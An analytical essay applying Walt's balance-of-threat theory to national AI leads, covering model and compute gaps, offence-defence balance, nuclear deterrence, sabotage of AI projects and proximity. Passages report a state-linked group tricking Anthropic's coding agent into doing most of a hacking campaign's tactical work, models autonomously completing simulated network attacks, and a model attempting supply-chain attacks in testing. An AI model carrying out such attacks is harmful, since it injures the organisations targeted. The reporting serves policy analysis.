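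The reply about Lakatos is weaker, because one can want a theory tested on evidence other than the evidence that suggested it without accepting his philosophy. Levy and Thompson's study of land and sea powers, published more than twenty years after Walt's book, gives Walt's theory some support of this kind. Walt's 1988 forecast about Iran shows that he could state a prediction in advance, though events never tested it properly.

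Schweller's objection is partly about definitions. He counts any move towards the stronger side as bandwagoning, even when that side poses no danger to the state that joins it. A government that joins a leader it does not fear is therefore not a counterexample to Walt. But Walt's four sources of threat also leave out what a leader can offer. A state might regard one leader as the greater threat and still join it for territory, money or technology. If a defender of Walt answers that the state cannot have felt very threatened, the reasoning is circular again. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure the rewards separately from the threat.

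Legro and Moravcsik object to Walt's reliance on perceived intent. They credit him with showing convincingly that alliances mainly serve to balance against threats, but deny that his explanation is realist. They define realism as explaining what states do by the distribution of material resources. They call theories liberal if they start from what states want, which depends on domestic politics, and "epistemic" if they start from shared beliefs. Walt's account of the Cold War relies on Western perceptions of Soviet aims, but they object that he does not clearly say whether those perceptions came from what the Soviet Union wanted or from beliefs about strategy. They argue that neither explanation is realist.

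They also question Walt's treatment of ideology as a rival explanation. In their reading, he rejects only the crude idea that governments ally with others who profess the same doctrine. A more common idea is that states ally against an ideology they find aggressive, and Walt includes this in his own theory as part of perceived intent. He treats both pan-Arabism and Soviet Marxism-Leninism this way. His finding that threat explains Middle Eastern alliances better than ideology does is less impressive if part of what he calls threat is ideology.

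Realists had not excluded intent as completely as this criticism suggests. Glenn Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, Balance, and Stability*, checked four standard books on the balance of power and noted that authors who expected states to balance against power alone sometimes warned that a powerful state might develop aggressive intentions. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, also defends Walt's theory. It argues that the theory is consistent with Waltz's, in which anarchy only "shapes and shoves" states and is one influence on foreign policy among several. But according to Legro and Moravcsik, Waltz thought Walt had mistaken an imaginative application of the existing theory for a new one.

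Whether the theory deserves the name "realist" makes no difference to its predictions. Legro and Moravcsik make the more useful point that nearly every theory of international relations predicts that states will ally against threats to their interests. Liberal theories, for example, predict that they will oppose aggressors. A coalition against an AI leader that looked aggressive would therefore be consistent with Walt's theory but would not favour it over those rivals. It would favour Walt's theory only if the four sources of threat together predicted who joined the coalition better than ideology or domestic politics could.

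### What a fair test of an AI leader would need

To test the claim that a country's AI lead will cause other states to align against it, researchers would have to publish their measures of threat and the weight given to each before they knew the outcome. They could estimate the weights from past alliances, as long as they tested the claim on different ones. They could also try a wide range of weights and make a prediction only when the two leading states ranked in the same order of threat under all of them.

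Applying one set of weights to many countries makes the test more demanding, because an analyst could not change the weights to explain one country without changing the predictions for the others. The state in the invented example was close to B. Suppose a second state is close to A instead, so that the proximity scores are swapped. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 for this state and B scores 0.55, so each of the two states should align with the leader that is farther away. With the weights that favour power and offensive capability, A is the greater threat to both states, scoring 0.87 against 0.64 for the second, so both should align with B. The two sets of weights therefore make different predictions only for states near B, and the behaviour of those states would show which set fits better.

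Researchers would also have to measure intent separately from alignment. Private letters and cabinet papers are the best source, but governments usually keep them closed for decades. For current cases, researchers could survey officials in many countries at regular intervals, asking the same questions about Washington and Beijing. They could also take defence reviews written before a government made its choice and ask readers who do not know what it chose to score them. Officials may not answer frankly, however, and governments write published reviews partly for foreign readers.

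The outcome, alignment, also needs a definition. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 interpretations of "alignment" in the literature and very few attempts to measure it with objective indicators. Walt's own use of his terms became looser over time. As Snyder points out, by 1988 Walt was treating balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types, and he wrote that states should align with one side while keeping cordial relations with the other. One researcher could say such a state is balancing, and another that it is hedging. Researchers studying AI would have to decide in advance whether banning a leader's firms from public networks or adopting its rival's export controls counts as alignment. Buying the rival's chips is weaker evidence, because the buyer may only have wanted a lower price.

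Finally, the researchers would have to say what result would count against the claim. They might predict that over the next five years, states more threatened by A will cut military and technological ties with A more often than states more threatened by B, after allowing for ideology and for what each leader offers. The claim would fail if the two groups cut ties with A equally often, or if the second group did so more often. The prediction needs a deadline because a defender could otherwise always say that the balancing was still to come.

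The choice of cases matters for the same reason. Snyder observes that the diplomatic history of the 1930s does not support Walt's view that states usually balance against threats, though he adds that the decade was hardly typical. A period of rapid progress in AI could later look just as atypical, so researchers should decide at the start which years and countries to test.

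## Aggregate power: how an AI lead becomes national strength

A state needs more than a better AI model to gain output, tax revenue or soldiers. Companies need enough chips to run the model at scale, firms and ministries have to use it, and their output has to rise. The government then has to turn part of the gain into armed forces, aid or loans. The process can stall at any step, and the American lead over China looks very different from one step to the next.

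### The lead in models

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimates the lead at roughly eight months.

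CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, shows how much the measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them not public, it performed like GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. CAISI is part of the American government, China's rival, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch's.

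Other measures suggest near parity. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford University's AI Index puts it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

A gap of a few per cent in test scores is compatible with a lead of many months. CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99% of the time. The two models look almost equal on such easy tasks,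 so a test made up mostly of them will hide a difference that matters on hard ones.

The lead also changes quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in July 2026 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best American model scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. The article suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months.

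Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other countries must therefore wait roughly as long as open-weight models lag the frontier before they can run something as good as the leader's current best. Since January 2026 that lag has averaged four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the lag.

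### The lead in computing power

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives shares of 75% and 15% for computing clusters in the two countries in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers have verified.

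ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. That works out to a little over three months for each of the four doublings in a 16-fold lead.

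A country gains much more from the same advantage in chips when it uses them to run models. With 16 times the chips, it can run 16 times as many copies of the same model, and aggregate power probably depends more on the total work those copies do than on the quality of the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that America's advantage in total computing power mattered more than whether China's models caught up. It predicted that they would match American models that year, but by CAISI's and Epoch's measures they did not.

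Chip supply can hold back either country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that the United States depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip.

A country's share of computing power would also change within a year or two if it gained or lost access to AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales make up about three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold.

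### Adoption, productivity and what the state can use

Adoption is harder to compare than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because people can run many of them without paying the developer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week. Many of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, so its user count doesn't measure American adoption. According to Caixin's summary of the Stanford index, China leads in robots, which may mean its factories are better placed to use AI.

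A country's firms can also benefit from a rival's models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. It also describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test that asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, though OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35. When a cheaper model is good enough for most work, owning the best one adds little to national output.

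Even wide adoption may not raise productivity for some time, because firms have to reorganise around a new technology. In 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and by 1920 they supplied about half. Factories gained most once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which often required a new building.

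Economic growth then has to become resources the government can use. It raises tax revenue gradually, and a legislature may prefer to spend the money on pensions rather than defense. New weapons take years to order and build. Governments can also fall out with the firms whose technology they need. Segal cites the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. He considers the more stable relationship between the Chinese state and its technology firms an advantage for China.

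A richer state can also offer other countries larger loans, more aid and a bigger market. But James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

### Whether a small lead widens by itself

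Some people expect AI to shorten this process by speeding up AI research. A leader whose models did part of the research would get better models sooner, and those models could do still more of it, so a lead of a few months might grow quickly. Segal warns that if systems can rapidly improve themselves, middle powers may never catch up. Rising costs make this more likely for countries without a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that staying at the leading edge costs two to three and a half times as much each year as it did the year before.

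China is better placed to keep up because it has strong developers who learn from the leader. As an example of how followers learn from a leader, Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting protein shapes that a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Chinese developers also use distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of computing power should set it back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months.

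This help would shrink if American companies kept their best models to themselves or made them harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data because of its new defences, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The supply of chips would still limit the leader, because automated researchers need computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI says the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years, after which their growth will depend more on total production. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion.

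### Whether power follows adoption

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power depends less on which country leads in inventing a technology than on which country spreads it across its economy. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but only after years of adjustment.

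In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because American firms spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers across the American economy. In other work he finds that China scores much higher on measures of innovation than of diffusion, so he thinks many observers overrate its technological power.

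Ding relies mainly on a few historical cases, and in each, people had to install the technology and learn to use it. AI reaches users over existing networks and can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, so it could spread faster than electricity did. But people would still have to settle who is liable for its mistakes and persuade hospitals to change how they work.

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, also treats national power as something that builds up over years. It holds that a state's power comes from its working population, their productivity and the government's ability to draw on both. In this theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger's power approaches the leading state's. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a conceptual paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the theory suits AI because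 AI acts on these sources of power. For example, China's working-age population is shrinking, so AI that replaces scarce workers could help China more than it would help a country with a growing workforce.

Small differences in growth matter a great deal in this theory. A challenger that has 70% of the leader's power and grows two percentage points faster each year would catch up in about 18 years. If AI added one point to the leader's annual growth and nothing to the challenger's, catching up would take about 36 years.

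### A six-month lead in numbers

The same lead in time gives a state a larger advantage in capability when capability doubles faster. If capability is measured by a quantity that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's is 2^(lead / doubling time). With a hypothetical six-month lead, the leader's capability is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4 times, its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, its rival's if it doubles every four months.

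Suppose both countries start with a 12-month doubling time, and AI research by AI cuts the leader's to four months. The result after a year depends on whether the follower speeds up too.

| | Leader's advantage after one year | Follower's lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up, follower does so six months later | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 5.7 times | 10 months |

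If the follower speeds up six months later, the advantage rises to 2.8 times and stops growing. Automated research could therefore widen a small lead quickly, but the lead keeps growing only if something prevents the follower from speeding up, such as a lack of chips or the loss of access to the leader's methods.

Suppose that full adoption of AI would raise each country's output by 20%, spread evenly over ten years. Adoption then adds two percentage points a year, and a country that starts six months late is one point behind. China's official growth rate has exceeded America's by more than one point in most recent years. If the pace of adoption limits the gains, the gap is one point whether the leader's models are 1.4 or 2.8 times better. A follower that completes adoption in eight years instead of ten catches up two and a half years after the leader starts.

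If adoption took only two years, output would rise by ten points a year, and the same late start would leave a country five points behind. The United States spends roughly 3% of its output on defence, so a gap of that size would matter militarily. A lead that kept growing could matter even more, especially if better models also sped up adoption. The dispute is therefore largely about how fast firms and governments can change and how long others can keep copying the leader.

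### Why expected power can alarm other states

Current leads in AI models are too short to have changed aggregate power much. Four to nine months gives an economy very little time to reorganise, and Chinese developers are still following closely. America's lead in computing power is larger and more durable, but most of its effect on national strength is still to come. Even spending on AI infrastructure is less than 1% of world output. So far, AI has mainly changed how much power other states expect the leaders to have.

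The expectation that a rival will grow stronger can be enough to alarm a government, because defences take years to build. If the government waits until the rival's economy and army have visibly pulled ahead, it may be too late to respond. In 1914, German leaders worried less about Russia's existing army than about the one they expected it to have by 1917, after a large expansion of its forces and railways. That fear made some of them more willing to risk war immediately.

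Other governments also have to act on forecasts that nobody can yet check. A cautious government may prepare for a six-month lead to keep growing, even if the chance of that is modest. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about advanced AI, whether or not they are right. A state might take preventive action against a rival because it wrongly thinks the rival will soon gain a decisive capability.

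The leaders' language can strengthen these beliefs. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, who has served as the president's AI adviser, has said that "every month counts." In June 2026 he put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Officials may say such things to win support at home, but people in Beijing can hear them as a claim that a short lead will decide the contest. Sacks's estimate could also reassure governments that fear American dominance, since it implies that China is close behind. For the same reason, it could give China's neighbours more cause to worry about Chinese power.

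## Offensive capability: when an AI lead endangers other states

Walt separates offensive capability from aggregate power because equally rich states can build very different forces. He expects states to unite against a country that is visibly able to attack, as they did in response to the German fleet before 1914. But in his 1985 article, he adds that when an attacker can conquer very quickly, a vulnerable state may see no point in resisting because its allies would arrive too late, and may bandwagon (side with the attacker) instead.

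### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. One of his measures is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If the state must spend more than a dollar, offence has the advantage. States then have an incentive to strike first, and even a state that only wants to be safe will frighten its neighbours when it arms.

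Beliefs about the offense-defense balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, most European general staffs thought attackers had the advantage and planned accordingly, but machine guns and trenches favored defenders.

Jervis also asked whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fortresses are of little use for invading another country, so a state that builds them suggests that its plans are defensive. When the same weapons serve both purposes, cautious and aggressive states buy the same ones, and their neighbours can infer little about their intentions from those purchases.

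AI falls mostly into this ambiguous category. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are used to design medicines or missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work in the same way, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a state's economic and military secrets. Other governments therefore have to judge a leading state's offensive capability mainly from what its systems do in tests and in the field.

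### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The most detailed public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

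A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, centred on the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February, AISI had estimated from a separate set of shorter tasks that the length of task models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

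These networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given the models a way in. AISI does not claim to know how Mythos Preview would perform against a well-defended system. The results are better evidence of danger to a poorly defended hospital network than to a defence ministry.

Even a model with a low success rate can be a threat when attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That estimate may be too high for a defended network, because each failure may alert the defenders.

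OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by rating it Critical for cyber capability. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that in a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and exploited two undisclosed flaws.

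Outside testing supports the increase but not the full claim. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges overall, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own assessment, Astra broke a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours, but that exploit only gives more control to someone who already has access to the machine.

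### Who can use the models, and for which side

A lead in cyber capability can be short-lived. Anthropic expected a rival company to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but AISI published similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within a month. Both companies are American, so this did not narrow the American lead over other countries. China's Kimi K3 narrowed that lead in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results from those models.

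One state may attack with a model built in another. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, and broke into a small number of them.

The same models can help defenders find and fix the flaws that attackers look for. Defenders can search their own code openly, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that AI-run attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Known campaigns have relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. But they also warn that models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. For now AI probably helps attackers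 most against careless targets, and well-run organisations with good models may end up safer.

Some defenders cannot get good models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, The New Stack reported, and OpenAI's published test results for Astra reflect a restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly identify its foreign users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

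For those countries, the offence-defence balance depends partly on decisions in Washington. If American agencies can search foreign networks with a model that the networks' owners cannot use, the United States gains offensive capability without building a new weapon. Sharing the model would reduce the threat. Chinese open-weight models are a fallback that no government can switch off, but they are weaker. In a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Chinese model Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models averaged about 20 such exploits.

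Cyber capability on its own only partly meets Walt's definition of a threat. A state can use it to steal secrets and cut off electricity, but not to occupy territory, so it somewhat resembles the sea power that secondary states tolerated in the past. It would be much more alarming if a state could use it to blind another country's air defences before an invasion.

### Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

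A nuclear-armed state can deter a much stronger rival as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways AI might remove this protection: by finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, by disabling the networks through which leaders command them, or by improving missile defence. They accept that a state which managed this could coerce and dominate its adversaries, but they doubt that any state will manage it.

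According to James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would need to locate every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at the same moment, and hit all of them before anyone could order a launch. A cyberattack on the command network would probably disrupt it only temporarily, so physical strikes would still have to follow, and the target can keep its most important systems off outside networks. Missile defences would then have to stop whatever survived, and even perfect defences would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. The attacker's leaders would also have to trust the whole plan without ever testing it.

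Even a near-perfect attack is not enough. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the attacker's missile defences stop 90% of them, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 82%, which still leaves the attacker with almost one chance in five of losing a city.

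Fearon cites an argument from computer science by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. To track hidden weapons, an attacker must combine data from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. Geist argues that this problem may be impossible for any computer to solve in practice, and that a defender can use decoys to make it arbitrarily harder. States have other options too. For example, if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not reach them.

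In contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Timing supports this argument, since decoys and submarines take years to build and AI has been improving over months. States with small arsenals are also much more vulnerable. With 20 launchers instead of 200, the chance that none survives the same attack is 82%, even without missile defence. Fearon himself accepts that AI could weaken some states' current deterrents, and that their efforts to restore them would be costly and sometimes dangerous.

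The objections to a disarming strike seem strong for the United States, Russia and, increasingly, China. But only nuclear-armed states and the allies that trust one to protect them can take reassurance from them. Most secondary states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against states without them.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The most far-reaching claim about offensive capability is that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. The lower level, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once. The higher level, a "strategic monopoly", would also overturn the nuclear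 balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy.

A state would need a very large lead to reach a monopoly. Patell and Guest (2026) think in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States might gain such a lead, because it has several advantages in AI development and a small lead could compound. As with aggregate power, the objection is that followers may speed up too.

An AI lead would also have to produce weapons to endanger other states. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to accelerate all military innovation at once. Fearon replies that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supplies and trained units, and that each of these involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. AI could speed up some of this work. Perhaps the most important question in the debate is how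 much of the testing and construction it could replace.

Next, the weapons would have to defeat everything rivals could use against them. Patell and Guest point out that the expected damage from retaliation would have to fall below a level the leader considered unacceptable, which raises again all the difficulties of a disarming nuclear strike. It is also unclear whether AI favours attackers in conventional war. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders more, because attacking troops must expose themselves to cross ground. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine stop Russian advances.

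Finally, the leader would have to keep its advantage indefinitely. Rivals might catch up in AI or find an advantage elsewhere. A believer in decisive advantage can answer that the leader would use its temporary superiority to prevent this, for instance by disabling its rivals' data centres. That answer is coherent, but it makes the result depend on what the leader is willing to do as well as on its technology.

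Someone who gives each of these four claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at about 6%. At 80% each, the figure is 41%. Fearon complains, with some justification, that sensible policy discussion is impossible if people may imagine any capability that physics allows. But even a 6% chance would be a serious risk for a government whose survival was at stake. Secondary states also have reason to worry about subnuclear dominance, a lesser advantage that would be enough to threaten the sovereignty of most countries and doesn't require a way to counter nuclear retaliation.

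### Sabotage as a response to the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if one state tried to dominate through AI, rivals would sabotage its projects before it gained such an advantage. They would do so whether they feared that the state would succeed or that it would lose control of its own AI. Each state would expect sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

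Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks that states could make on an AI leader, starting with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training data or degrade a model. States could then move on to open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, missile strikes on data centres and, in the extreme, wider war. They doubt that a leader could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

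There are historical precedents. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium.

RAND researchers are more sceptical. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that Beijing may not want to stop American progress at all. It may prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and put them to use faster.

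These objections apply mostly to open attacks. A state can carry out covert sabotage without hitting hundreds of targets or starting a war. But covert sabotage is less useful for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage it, yet the attacks they consider easiest could be mistaken for an ordinary failed training run. Their prediction is also hard to check, since outsiders may never learn whether such an attack took place.

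*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines what might lead a state to attack a rival's AI programme. Patell and Guest place that paper's estimate of the risk at the low end of the literature and the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A summary of the RAND work in the newsletter Import AI, like Mueller, emphasises what leaders believe about powerful AI. The risk could therefore rise quickly after an impressive demonstration. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead.

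Sabotage of a leading state's AI projects would support only part of Walt's theory. It would show that states act against a growing offensive threat, but a theory based on power alone also predicts action against the strongest state. It would not show whom other states choose as allies, which Walt set out to explain. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in September 1980 and Israel destroyed it the following June, but the two did not become allies even though both feared Iraq.

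Sabotage could even make a counter-coalition less likely. If China could stop a dangerous American project by itself, or the United States a Chinese one, secondary states would benefit without joining a coalition. Most of them could not carry out such an attack. Some would also suffer from it, because their companies and ministries run on the data centres the saboteur would disable. They might then see the saboteur as the greater threat.

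## Proximity: whether distance still matters when power is digital

Proximity is the source of threat that AI seems most likely to weaken. Software crosses an ocean as easily as a river, so a leading AI state might be able to reach the power grid or ministries of a country that had relied on distance for its safety. If distance no longer mattered at all, an American AI lead could alarm countries that American armies never alarmed, and a Chinese lead could worry Brazil as much as Vietnam.

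### Why distance reduces threat

Walt included proximity because states find it harder to use force far from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding had given this idea its standard form in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) as the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a state's military strength falls with distance from its base. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles 2016) describes his diagram, which reduces the world to two countries at points A and B on a line. A vertical line at each point shows how strong that country is at home, and a sloping line shows how its strength declines toward the other.

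Suppose A has strength S_A at home and loses c of it for every thousand kilometres its forces travel, while B has strength S_B at home and lies d thousand kilometres away. A can overpower B on B's own territory only if S_A − cd is greater than S_B. With made-up figures of 100 for A, 60 for B and a loss of 10 per thousand kilometres, A arrives with a strength of 70 if B is 3,000 kilometres away and 40 if B is 6,000 kilometres away. A can therefore conquer B at the shorter distance, but at the longer one the two countries are fairly safe from each other.

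An army's power declines faster with distance when it has to cross an ocean, because ships have to carry the troops, land them and keep them supplied. In 1982 Britain had a far larger economy and navy than Argentina, but to retake the Falkland Islands it had to send a fleet almost 13,000 kilometres. It could bring only about 40 combat jets, many fewer than Argentina could fly from its own mainland. A state can reduce this loss of power by keeping forces near where it may have to fight, as the United States does in Japan and South Korea.

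The gradient also implies that states will tend to ally with their neighbors' neighbors. Walt's book cites Kautilya, an ancient Indian writer on statecraft, who classed the ruler next door as an enemy and the ruler beyond him as a friend. France and Russia, on either side of Germany, formed such an alliance in the 1890s.

Boulding thought that aircraft and missiles were making his gradient less important because they let states send violence over long distances much more easily. But a rival can buy the same aircraft, and the side fighting near its own bases still needs fewer resources to get them into battle. Digital power would be a more drastic change. If c fell to zero, the condition would become S_A > S_B. Any stronger state could then overpower any weaker one wherever it was, so proximity would drop out of Walt's list.

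### The claim that digital threats have no location

Papageorgiou and colleagues make nearly this claim in their study of China. They apply Walt's four sources of threat to emerging technologies, including AI, 5G networks and quantum computing, and call geographic proximity "obsolete" for technologies that cross borders. Their table includes examples for the other three sources but none for proximity.

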